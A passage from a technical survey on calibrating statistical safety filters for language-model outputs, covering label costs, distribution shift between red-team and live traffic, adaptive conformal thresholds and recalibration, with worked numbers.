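| Conditional conformal threshold | 90.3% | 88.7% | 15.5 |

Most of the gain came from letting the threshold vary with difficulty. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with a 95% target, the varying threshold covered 88.5% of the worst group with or without the conformal correction, compared with 79.9% for a single threshold. The shortfall from 95% does not contradict the theorem, because Ye and colleagues measured coverage in five bands of difficulty, while their features described a smooth curve. A team that needs a guarantee for a particular group should include that group among the features.

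### The cost in labels

A guarantee on joint failures in each group requires a separate sample from each group, with every response graded on every harm dimension. Suppose a team has three harm dimensions and ten topics, and wants 95% confidence that the joint failure rate is at most 1% in every topic. Dividing the allowed 5% chance of error (δ) equally among the topics gives each one 0.5%. Each topic then needs 528 responses without a joint failure, since 0.99⁵²⁸ is just under 0.005.

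| Guarantee at a 1% limit | Responses | Labels on three dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Overall, on average over calibration sets | 99 | 297 |
| Overall, with 95% confidence | 299 | 897 |
| Each of ten topics, on average | 990 | 2,970 |
| All ten topics, with 95% confidence | 5,280 | 15,840 |
| All 50 combinations of ten topics and five languages, with 95% confidence | 34,400 | 103,200 |

Adding dimensions means more labels per response, but the number of responses to grade depends mainly on the number of groups. Software can sort prompts by topic before anyone grades the responses, so rare topics don't necessarily require more grading. For a topic that makes up 1% of traffic, the team would need about 52,800 logged prompts to get 528 cases, but graders would see only those 528. Label-conditional guarantees don't have this advantage, because the team has to grade a response to learn whether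 it is a joint failure.

With these minimum sample sizes, a good model would often fail. If the true joint failure rate is 0.1% in every topic, the chance of no joint failures in all 5,280 responses is about 0.5%. With about 1,260 responses per topic, or about 37,800 labels in total, the team could allow up to four joint failures in each topic, and such a model would pass in all ten topics about 91% of the time. Pooling topics would require fewer labels, but the limit would then apply only to the pool, so a topic that made up a tenth of it could have a joint failure rate of 10%.

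## Reweighting, worst-case bounds and online correction under shift

Separate limits for each group stay valid when the mix of groups changes, but they need enough labels in every group. A team that has already labelled a red-team set may prefer to correct its overall bound instead. Several methods make this correction, and each replaces exchangeability with another assumption.

The two-group example is a useful test of these methods. Adversarial prompts make up 90% of the red-team set but only 1% of real traffic. Harmful content is therefore more common in the red-team set than in traffic (7.2% against 0.13%), and wrongful refusal is less common (0.4% against 3.96%). Suppose the team has labelled 1,000 red-team prompts, of which 900 are adversarial.

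### Weighting cases by how common they are in traffic

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, weight each calibration case by a density ratio:

w(x) = (density of prompt x in deployment) / (density of prompt x in calibration).

In the example, an adversarial prompt has weight 0.01/0.90, or 1/90, and a benign prompt has weight 0.99/0.10, or 9.9, so one benign response counts as much as 891 adversarial ones.

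This changes one step of the rank proof. Each of the n+1 cases is equally likely to be the new one under exchangeability, but with this kind of shift, the probability that case i is the new one is its weight divided by the total weight of all n+1 cases. The threshold is therefore the lowest calibration score for which cases scoring at or below it hold at least a share 1−α of the total weight. The new case's weight counts towards the total, but its unknown score is treated as infinite.

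The 900 adversarial calibration responses have a weight of 1/90 each and the 100 benign ones 9.9 each, for a total of 1,000. A new benign prompt adds 9.9, or 0.98% of the new total. The threshold for benign prompts is therefore infinite for any α below 0.98%, whereas with 1,000 unweighted cases it would be finite at an α of 0.1%. At α = 5%, the scores above the threshold can have a total weight of at most 50.5. The new prompt takes up 9.9 of this, which leaves room for four benign calibration responses and 89 adversarial ones.

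A common rule of thumb for the effective sample size is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it gives 1,000²/9,801, or about 102, so the team's 1,000 labelled responses give roughly the precision of 102.

The main assumption behind reweighting is that the distribution of score vectors for a given prompt stays the same. This includes how the scores depend on one another, which affects the rate of joint failures. Suppose an update leaves the rates of harmful content and false claims unchanged on every prompt but makes the two failures coincide more often. Reweighting would still give the correct rate for each failure, but its estimate of the joint rate would be too low.

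The team also needs the weights, which Tibshirani and colleagues estimate by training a classifier to distinguish calibration inputs from deployment inputs. This requires no labels on the deployment responses. An input's weight is proportional to the classifier's odds that it came from deployment. They tested this on 1,503 measurements of aerofoil noise, with an artificial shift and a 90% coverage target. Ordinary conformal prediction covered 82.2% of the shifted cases, weighting with the true ratios covered 90.8%, and weighting with estimated ratios covered 91.0%.

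Those data had only five input variables, and density ratios for text are much harder to estimate. Tibshirani and colleagues note that if a shift acts through a simpler variable, such as the group a prompt belongs to, the weights depend only on each group's share of the calibration and deployment data. But the prompts within each group must also have the same distribution in both, and red-team attacks may not resemble real ones. The shares must also be accurate. If 3% of traffic were adversarial instead of the assumed 1%, the harmful content rate would be 0.29%, more than twice the 0.13% that the original weights imply.

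Angelopoulos and colleagues also describe weights for label shift, where the frequency of each outcome changes but the distribution of inputs that lead to it stays the same. A team could use these weights if joint failures became more common in traffic but still came from the same kinds of prompt.

The weighted guarantee is marginal, meaning that it averages over possible calibration sets. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) studies guarantees for one particular calibration set, and notes that some bounds depend on the largest weight. In the two-group example, dividing the 1,000 calibration points by the largest weight, 9.9, gives 101, almost the same as the effective sample size. In the paper's example, the weight is about 21 for a small part of the population and 0.99 elsewhere. With a bound based on the largest weight, the calibration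 set counts as about 21 times smaller, although the rule of thumb puts the effective sample size at about 80% of the full set.

### Prompts unlike any in the calibration set

Weighting can only correct for prompts that could have appeared in the calibration set. *KMM-CP* (2026), which proposes another way to estimate the weights, states this as a standard assumption. Suppose 5% of traffic is in a language that the red team never used. The density ratio for these prompts is infinite, so a new prompt in that language gets all the weight and the threshold is infinite. This is correct because the calibration data contain no information about such prompts. A filter would have to block the responses or send them to a person.

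Estimated weights can hide a lack of relevant calibration data. In the aerofoil test, one type of classifier sometimes assigned a probability of 1 to an input coming from deployment. To avoid infinite weights, Tibshirani and colleagues limited its probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99, so no weight could exceed 99. If the calibration weights add up to 1,000, a prompt in the new language then gets only 99/1,099, or 9%, of the total weight. Because this is below α = 10%, the method would return a finite threshold even without relevant calibration data. If every response in the new language exceeded that threshold, the overall miscoverage could reach 5% + 0.95 × 10%, or 14.5%.

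Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certify or Refuse*, study a related problem in which a question-answering system must answer at least a fixed share of the shifted traffic while keeping the error rate among its answers below a limit. They prove that if a team knows only an upper bound on the weights, no procedure can reliably certify every achievable target, however much data the team has.

Liu and colleagues also ran 1,024 simulated settings. Their method certified 583 of them with the true weights but only 8 with weights estimated under a simplified model of the shift, with no violations in either case. Weighted conformal prediction, which is not guaranteed to meet both requirements, violated them by a statistically significant margin in 40 settings. In a test on real data, they moved from questions about Wikipedia articles to questions about news stories, and their method certified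 nothing.

### Subtracting the distance between distributions

Another approach leaves the threshold alone and weakens the guarantee. The total-variation distance d between two distributions is the largest difference between their probabilities for any one event. In the example, a prompt is adversarial with probability 90% in calibration and 1% in deployment, so d is at least 0.89. It can be larger if the prompts within each group also differ between calibration and deployment.

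At any fixed threshold, the miscoverage rate can be at most d higher in deployment than in calibration. Averaging over independent calibration sets gives

coverage in deployment ≥ 1 − α − d.

A 90% guarantee therefore falls to 1%. Rahman and colleagues prove this bound for their role-specific thresholds.

*Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) gives a more general bound that also allows dependent data. The bound is 1−α minus a weighted average of distances, one for each calibration case i. Each distance measures how much the distribution of the whole sequence of scores changes when the new case swaps places with case i. For independent data, each distance can be as large as 2d − d². In this example d = 0.89, which gives 0.988, so the general bound guarantees nothing.

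The distance between the scores can be much smaller than the distance between the prompts. If the team records only whether each response is harmful or a wrongful refusal, and no response is both, the distance between the red-team set and traffic is about 7.1 percentage points. The miscoverage limit would then rise from 10% to about 17%. But the team needs labelled traffic to measure this distance, and it could use that traffic to calibrate directly.

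*Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) uses a one-sided distance, the largest amount by which the failure rate in deployment exceeds the rate in calibration at any threshold. With a red-team calibration set, this distance is zero for harm if adversarial responses exceed every harm cut-off at least as often as benign ones. It is at least 3.6 points for wrongful refusal, so the same set can support a harm limit and still give a badly wrong refusal limit.

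Subtracting a distance weakens the guarantee most when α is small. If the limit is 0.1% and the distributions differ by only 1 percentage point, the guaranteed limit becomes 1.1%, eleven times as high. Barber and colleagues note this weakness and give a multiplicative alternative under stronger assumptions.

Barber and colleagues' method is better suited to gradual drift. It uses weights chosen in advance, for example ρ^(n+1−i) for case i, with ρ slightly below 1 so that recent cases count most. If the cases are independent and their distribution shifts by at most ε from one case to the next, the loss of coverage is at most 2ε/(1−ρ). If the distribution changed abruptly k cases ago, the loss is at most ρᵏ. On data about electricity transfers between two Australian states, with a 90% target, ordinary conformal prediction covered 85.2% of cases and weighting with ρ = 0.99 covered 89.0%. When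 they shuffled the data, the ordinary method covered 89.9%, so the shortfall came from the drift.

These weights limit how small α can be. With ρ = 0.99, the calibration weights never add up to more than 99, so the new case always has at least 1% of the total weight. The smallest useful α is therefore 1%, however long the log is. An α of 0.1% needs ρ = 0.999. With that ρ, the bound on lost coverage takes about 6,900 new labelled responses to fall below 0.1 percentage points after an abrupt change.

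### Worst-case bounds over nearby distributions

A team that cannot estimate the shift can assume a limit on its size and calibrate for the worst distribution within that limit. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, describe one such method by Cauchois and colleagues. Given a limit on the divergence between the calibration and deployment distributions, the method finds a stricter level that keeps miscoverage at or below α for every distribution within the limit.

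The stricter level is easy to calculate for two kinds of limit on the shift. If the total-variation distance is at most d, the team can calibrate at α − d, provided d is less than α. If no kind of prompt is more than B times as common in deployment as in calibration, the team can calibrate at α/B, because the shift can then multiply any failure rate by at most B.

In the two-group example, the first option is impossible for any α below 89%. For the second, B is 9.9, so guaranteeing a 1% limit in traffic means calibrating at about 0.1%, which needs at least 989 cases. The factor is exactly right for wrongful refusal because all the refusals follow benign prompts, the kind the red-team set underrepresents most. Multiplying the red-team rate of 0.4% by 9.9 gives the true traffic rate of 3.96%. For harmful content the factor is far too cautious. It turns a red-team rate of 7.2% into a limit of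 71%, when the true rate in traffic is 0.13%.

Choosing d or B is difficult. Gibbs and Candès note that the setting of Cauchois and colleagues has no data from which to estimate the size of the shift. If the limit is too small, the guarantee fails, and if it is too large, the threshold is useless. In simulations by Liu and colleagues, a worst-case method of this type certified none of the 1,024 settings.

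### Attacks within a defined set of edits

Adversarially robust conformal methods apply the same idea to single inputs. Gendler and colleagues developed one in 2022 for image classifiers, to handle small changes that an attacker makes to an image. A version for prompts could work as follows, assuming the model always gives the same response to the same prompt.

1. Define N(x), the set of edits an attacker may make to prompt x, including no edit.

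2. Replace the score S(x) with the worst score the attacker can reach, M(x) = max S(x′) over all x′ in N(x).

3. Set the conformal threshold from the values of M on the calibration prompts.

If the unedited prompts are exchangeable, the new prompt's M is at or below the threshold with probability at least 1−α. When it is, every permitted edit of that prompt also scores at or below the threshold.

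For a joint failure, the team should combine each edit's scores before taking the maximum over edits. For responses that are both harmful and false, this means taking the smaller of the two scores for each edit, then the largest of these values. The reverse order could pair the harm caused by one edit with the false claim caused by another. The guarantee would still hold, but the threshold could be higher than necessary.

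The amount of computation grows quickly. If a prompt has 50 words and each has ten possible substitutes, there are 500 ways to change one word and 122,500 ways to change two. The guarantee also doesn't cover edits outside N(x), so an attacker could translate the request, spread it over several messages or write a new prompt from scratch. In the two-group example, the method would not correct the refusal rate, because the shift comes from a different mix of prompts, not from edits to the prompts.

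### Adjusting the threshold after each labelled response

Adaptive conformal inference, the method that Gibbs and Candès propose, needs no model of the shift. It replaces α with a working level α_t and updates it after each response:

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t).

Here err_t is 1 if response t scored above its threshold (a miss) and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size. A miss lowers α_t, which raises the threshold for the next response, while each covered response lowers the threshold slightly.

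For any sequence of data, the share of misses over T responses differs from α by at most

(max(α₁, 1−α₁) + γ) / (γT).

The proof relies on α_t never moving far outside the range from 0 to 1. If α_t drops below 0, the threshold is infinite and no miss can occur, so α_t rises again. If α_t goes above 1, every response is a miss, so α_t falls. Adding up all the updates then shows that the total excess of misses over the target equals (α₁ − α_{T+1})/γ, which is bounded because α_t is.

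This controls a long-run average, not the probability of failure on the next case. In the two-group example, a method with a 1% target could miss on every adversarial prompt and no benign ones and still meet its target exactly.

The average can also hide a slow reaction to an attack. Suppose every adversarial response scores higher than every benign one, and the team keeps its 1,000 red-team scores as the calibration set. With a 1% target, the threshold should settle near the boundary between the groups, where 1% of traffic lies above it. About 90% of the calibration scores also lie above it, so α_t is about 0.9. If an attack campaign then makes all the traffic adversarial, nearly every response is a miss at first. With γ = 0.005, the value Gibbs and Candès use in their experiments, the number of misses must exceed what the target allows by 162 before α_t falls to 0.09. A tenth of the adversarial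 responses would still exceed the threshold at that point.

A step size of 0.05 would cut the excess to about 16 but make the threshold unstable. If α_t started at 0.01, a single miss would make it negative, and the threshold would be infinite for roughly the next 80 responses. The method in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) has bounds for shorter periods and adapts to changes in the size of the shift.

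Every update also needs a label. To apply the method to any-failure, graders must check each passing response on every dimension. With α = 1% and γ = 0.005, the bound is 199/T, so guaranteeing an average within 0.1 percentage points of the target takes 199,000 labelled responses, or up to 597,000 labels on three dimensions. If a language model supplies the labels, the method controls the rate of failures as judged by that model. Separate updates for harmful content and false claims would control the two average rates but not how often both failures occur in the same response. Controlling that rate requires running the update on a joint score.

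In *PromptShift-CRC*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) tested whether giving more weight to similar past prompts improves this method. They proved that the long-run bound is the same for any weights, so meeting the target on average is not evidence that the weights are good. They used simulated streams and outputs from small language models on multiple-choice questions, questions about common misconceptions and toxicity prompts. All the online methods met their targets. After a shift, the similarity weights gave almost the same violation rate as a simple window of recent cases with equally tight thresholds.

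### Sixteen transfers between datasets

Kotte tested static and adaptive thresholds under a much larger shift, calibrating on one dataset and releasing outputs on another. Of the 16 transfers, twelve were for finding names in text and went from newswire to social media or Wikipedia, and four went from trivia questions to real search queries. The target was an average loss of at most 10% among released outputs. Conformal risk control with a fixed threshold missed the target on 14 transfers. An adaptive update also missed it on 14 at each of the seven step sizes tested, from 0.001 to 0.1.

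The models' average loss on the new datasets ranged from 40% to 84%. The minimum-blocking formula implies that even a perfect filter would have to block 33% to 83% of outputs. The fixed threshold and the adaptive update at the main step size each succeeded twice, in every case by releasing almost nothing. This kind of adaptive update also controls the loss per request, which can be far below the loss among released outputs.

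Another problem with the test is that the printed update lowers the confidence required for release after an error. This makes the filter more lenient, whereas the rule of Gibbs and Candès makes it more cautious. The results suggest that the experiments used the printed version. On social media text, the smallest model released 99% of its outputs, with an average loss of 0.53. Over the 1,287 cases in that dataset, with γ = 0.01, a rule that tightened after errors should have kept the average loss per request below about 0.18, unless the threshold reached its permitted limit. The 14 failures are therefore weak evidence against adaptive conformal inference itself, although no update could remove the need to block so many outputs.

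Kotte also tested an anytime-valid monitor, whose error bounds hold simultaneously at every point in a stream. For each candidate threshold, the monitor tracks the average loss of all outputs that score above it and adds a margin for sampling error to get an upper bound. It releases an output only if the output clears at least one threshold whose upper bound is within the target.

The monitor certified none of the 16 transfers and violated the target on none, because it blocked practically every output. A filter with a perfect confidence score could have met the target on every transfer while releasing from about 17% of outputs on the hardest to 67% on the easiest. With a 40% target, the monitor released 56% of one model's outputs on the social media transfer without violating the target.

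Such a monitor needs many labels when the limit on the error rate is strict. Under the published formula, a single threshold needs about 210 labelled outputs without an error to meet a 10% limit with 90% confidence, and about 25,500 to meet a 1% limit. A binomial test with a fixed sample size would need 22 and 230. The gap arises partly because the monitor's margin ignores the low variance of rare failures. The bound also applies to the average error rate so far, so a long run without errors can hide a sudden change for a while.

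The team needs labels for blocked outputs as well as released ones. Kotte proves that if the team labels only the outputs it releases, no method that ever releases an output can guarantee the target under arbitrary shift, because the first release might be a failure.

*Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) reports better results for a similar monitor on medical exam questions and school mathematics problems. Most of its 16 test conditions changed the order of the questions, for example from easy to hard. With a 5% limit, conformal risk control failed in all ten repetitions of two mathematics streams, with error rates of 5.4% and 14.6%. The monitor had no violations in any condition.

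### Recalibrating on a sample of live traffic

A team that recalibrates on a random sample of logged traffic does not need density ratios or a limit on the size of the shift. Rahman and colleagues note that recalibrating on labelled cases from the new distribution removes the distance term from the bound. The team then only has to assume that the next period resembles the one it sampled.

The table compares 95% upper bounds on the two failure rates. Each row uses 1,000 labelled responses and the number of failures the team would expect. The reweighted bounds assume exact group shares and divide the confidence error equally between the groups.

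| Method | Harmful content (true rate 0.13%) | Wrongful refusal (true rate 3.96%) |
|---|---|---|
| Red-team set, no correction | 8.7% | 0.9%, which is too low |
| Red-team set, plus a distance of 0.89 | 97.7% | 89.9% |
| Red-team set, times the largest weight of 9.9 | 86% | 9.0% |
| Red-team set, reweighted by group | 3.7% | 9.8% |
| Random sample of traffic | 0.5% | 5.2% |

The random sample gives the tightest valid bound in both columns. The 1,000 reweighted red-team responses give estimates with about the same variance as 100 random responses would for wrongful refusal, and about 260 for harmful content.

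Weighting is more useful within the log, where the team chooses the sampling rates and so knows the weights exactly. Suppose the team can identify the adversarial 1% of logged prompts and labels 110 of them along with 890 benign ones. These 1,000 labels are as informative as about 2,100 random ones for harmful content and about 900 for wrongful refusal. Every kind of prompt in the log can be selected, so the overlap problem does not arise for the logged period.

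The team should also recalibrate after changing the model or its instructions. Salem and colleagues calibrated a filter with a 10% error limit and then changed the prompt template. With a more formal wording, the error rate was 7.8%. With a template for step-by-step reasoning, it rose to 20.3%, and recalibrating on responses to that template lowered it to 6.7%. Reweighting the questions would not have helped, because the old threshold failed even though the questions had not changed.

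Repeated calibration requires many labels when the limit is strict. To establish a 0.1% limit on a joint failure with 95% confidence, a team needs at least 2,995 new responses each time, or almost 9,000 labels if each response is labeled on three dimensions. If it recalibrates every week and wants 95% confidence that all 52 bounds in a year are correct, it needs at least 6,944 responses a week. If an attack campaign begins the day after a calibration, that week's bound may not hold.
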